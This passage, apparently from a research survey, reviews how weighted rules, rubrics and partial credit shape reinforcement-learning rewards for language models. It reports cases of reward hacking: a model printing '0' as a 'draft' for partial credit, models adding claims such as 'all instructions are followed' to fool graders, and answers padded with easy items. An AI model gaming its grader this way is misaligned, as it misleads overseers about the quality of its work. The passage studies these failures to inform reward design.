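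De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version of the model only once and did not try a separate, fixed judge. Their method also differs from weighted argumentation, where an argument's strength depends on facts and declared attacks, not on how well it is worded. A logic solver checked that the two duties in each dilemma conflicted, but it treated both as absolute, so nothing in the system expressed that preventing serious harm might outweigh keeping a promise. The paper suggests weighted constraints as a remedy. Base weights in an argument graph would serve the same purpose, but the study did not test them.

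### Rule-based rewards for chatbots

Language-model developers already use weighted criteria on a large scale. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used them to teach a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing safe ones. They broke the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true.

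The system multiplies these probabilities to see how well a response fits classes such as "ideal", "less good" and "unacceptable". Suppose the chatbot should refuse a request, and the grader gives its response a 0.9 probability of refusing, 0.3 of being judgmental and 0.1 of complying. An ideal response refuses, is not judgmental and does not comply, which gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.57. A less good one refuses and does not comply, but is judgmental, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.24. An unacceptable one complies, which gives 0.1. The system then divides each of these scores by their total, which gives 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11.

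The arithmetic is the same as for the fuzzy product "and", but the inputs are probabilities. A score of 0.3 for "judgmental" means the grader sees a 30% chance that the tone is judgmental, not that the tone is mildly judgmental.

The reward adds a weighted sum of the statement and class probabilities to the chatbot's usual reward for helpfulness. To set the weights, a program looks at pairs of responses whose order follows from the rules and minimises the average of

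loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better one)

The loss is zero only if the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. This sets a minimum margin, which verdicts alone don't. But the minimum is the same whether the worse response is a slightly preachy refusal or a set of dangerous instructions.

In human evaluations, 97.3 percent of the trained chatbot's responses were free of unsafe content, and it answered 97.0 percent of the safe requests. On the same two measures, a chatbot trained on human safety ratings scored 100 and 84.7 percent, and one trained without safety data scored 93.6 and 98.1 percent. The method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, but it depended on a strong grader. The largest model judged 94 percent of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44 percent. The results show that weighted rules can train a chatbot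 to strike a useful compromise between avoiding unsafe content and answering safe requests. Whether the probabilities helped remains unclear, because the main experiments include no version with plain yes-or-no answers.

### Rubrics and how to grade a criterion

A rubric extends the idea to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each question has its own list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight and a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The usual reward is

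reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Pitfalls can have negative weights, and the result stays between 0 and 1. This resembles AJAR's counting, but with weights. The reward has many levels, but each criterion is still either met or not met.

Asking a language model for a finer score doesn't necessarily produce one. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), Llama3-70B could give any score from 0 to 1 for how well a response followed a rule, but it mostly gave 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper instead used the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", which again confuses the model's confidence with the degree to which the response follows the rule. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) avoids this by describing in words what each whole-number level means and giving the grader worked examples. A designer could define the corners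 of a membership function in the same way.

Adding criteria doesn't guarantee a finer reward either. Rubric training usually compares several answers to the same prompt, so a criterion is useful only if it distinguishes between them. *RuACT* (2026) split broad criteria into finer ones and found that 64 percent of the new criteria gave the same verdict on all eight answers. For the household, this would be like adding thresholds at 50, 55 and 60 percent above average use when every agent is already below 40 percent.

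The exact weights may matter less. *RUBAS* (2026) trained three models for safety with either fixed weights or weights that a language model chose for each task. The fixed weights did slightly better on safety overall, by 0.1 to 3 points in the reported comparisons, and usefulness differed by at most 1 point.

### When partial credit helps

Partial credit can get learning started when full success is rare. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a rubric reward did better than a pass-or-fail reward, which was so often zero that many groups of answers gave the model nothing to learn from. It also did better than a single overall rating, which was graded but noisy. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gave a programming model credit for code that was valid or ran without errors. That model was the only one to pass any tests, but it passed them on only 1 of 20 prompts. Its training also started from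 a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

Other comparisons favour pass-or-fail rewards. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and measured how often it met every criterion. The untrained model scored 51.4 percent. Training raised this to 58.1 with an all-or-nothing reward and to 53.6 with a reward for the share of criteria met. The test favours the all-or-nothing reward because both count only responses that meet every criterion. The partial reward still did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, at 64.4 against 56.4 percent. A half-and-half mixture reportedly scored 55.7, but its three category scores average only 52.8, which would put it last of the three rewards.

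A model can also learn to pursue partial credit instead of solving the task. In *Agnostics* (2025), a programming model received 0.2 for code that ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for code that passed every test. It learned to submit "drafts" that ignored the problem and printed something like "0", and it solved fewer problems than a comparison model.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when the best answer gets the highest reward. The paper analyses policy gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each answer directly. In a simple case, the push towards an answer is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer with reward 0.8 with probability 0.2, an excellent one with reward 1 with probability 0.01, and bad answers with reward −1 the rest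 of the time. The average reward is −0.62, so the push is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent one. The mediocre answer soon dominates, and the model may hardly ever try the excellent one again.

The effect also appeared in tests with a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while a pass-or-fail reward could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only the partial reward worked.

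Whether the household would get stuck at 12 percent above the average depends partly on how similar its options are. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer delays learning even more if it pulls the policy away from the best answer, but need not block progress if the two answers are similar. Using 12 percent more than the average is very close to using 10 percent more, so a fuzzy degree of fair use is more likely to lead the household from one to the other. The risk of getting stuck is greater when partial credit rewards a different kind of behaviour, such as storing energy without ever sharing it. Chaput's agents learn with Q-tables rather than policy gradients, so the theory may not apply to them directly.

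### Claims that satisfy the judge

A finer reward doesn't help if the agent can raise its score without behaving better. He and colleagues found that their model added phrases to its answers that could mislead the grader, such as "all instructions are followed". They responded by adding a criterion against excessive self-evaluation. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related problem called "vacuous credit", in which the grader gives a high score to empty reassurance or generic safety advice that lacks the required content.

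These tricks can also earn every answer to a prompt full marks, so that the rubric no longer separates good answers from bad ones. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model increasingly claimed to have met the rubric, and late in its training all eight answers received full marks on 41.2 percent of the prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that performance on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell as training continued, and proposed scoring a random selection of the criteria each time. An experiment on the energy grid should therefore measure behaviour throughout training, because a final score alone could miss such a decline.

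The household has fewer chances to benefit from empty claims, because its judge uses meter readings rather than text. It could still exploit a faulty meter or misreport facts about itself.

### Changing only how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to the experiment needed to test graded moral judges. It trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to give medical advice, and in several versions it kept the wording of the criteria the same and changed only how they were combined. It then measured coverage with the kind of rubric used in training, and appropriateness with criteria written by doctors and not used in training. Each version had three runs.

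| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion adds its own weight | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that pay only if every member holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, pass or fail | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, four levels of credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The reward that added up separate criteria did the most damage, because an answer could make up for a missing decision with easy points. Before any training, naming an extra item in an answer raised this reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. One trained model mentioned calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters of other text. Changing the weights didn't help, and appropriateness was 25.3.

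Four levels of credit within each group worked about as well as pass or fail, and the difference of 0.5 is well within the variation between runs. In this experiment, whether criteria could compensate for each other mattered much more than how finely the judge scored them. Some gradation was still useful. When all the criteria formed a single pass-or-fail group, about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards, and coverage fell to 33.5.

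This is a warning about moral judges that add up pros and cons, whether they count them or sum their final strengths. The groups work like a fuzzy "and", and each rewritten group has a failure clause that cancels the group's credit, much like a full-strength attack under DF-QuAD. However, the experiment contained no excuses, so it doesn't test defence, and a language model scored the answers, not doctors. None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training.

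Preventing compensation between criteria, as a veto does, can also create flat regions in the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets no reward if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more of them are only partly met. Raising an essential criterion's score from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore earns nothing.
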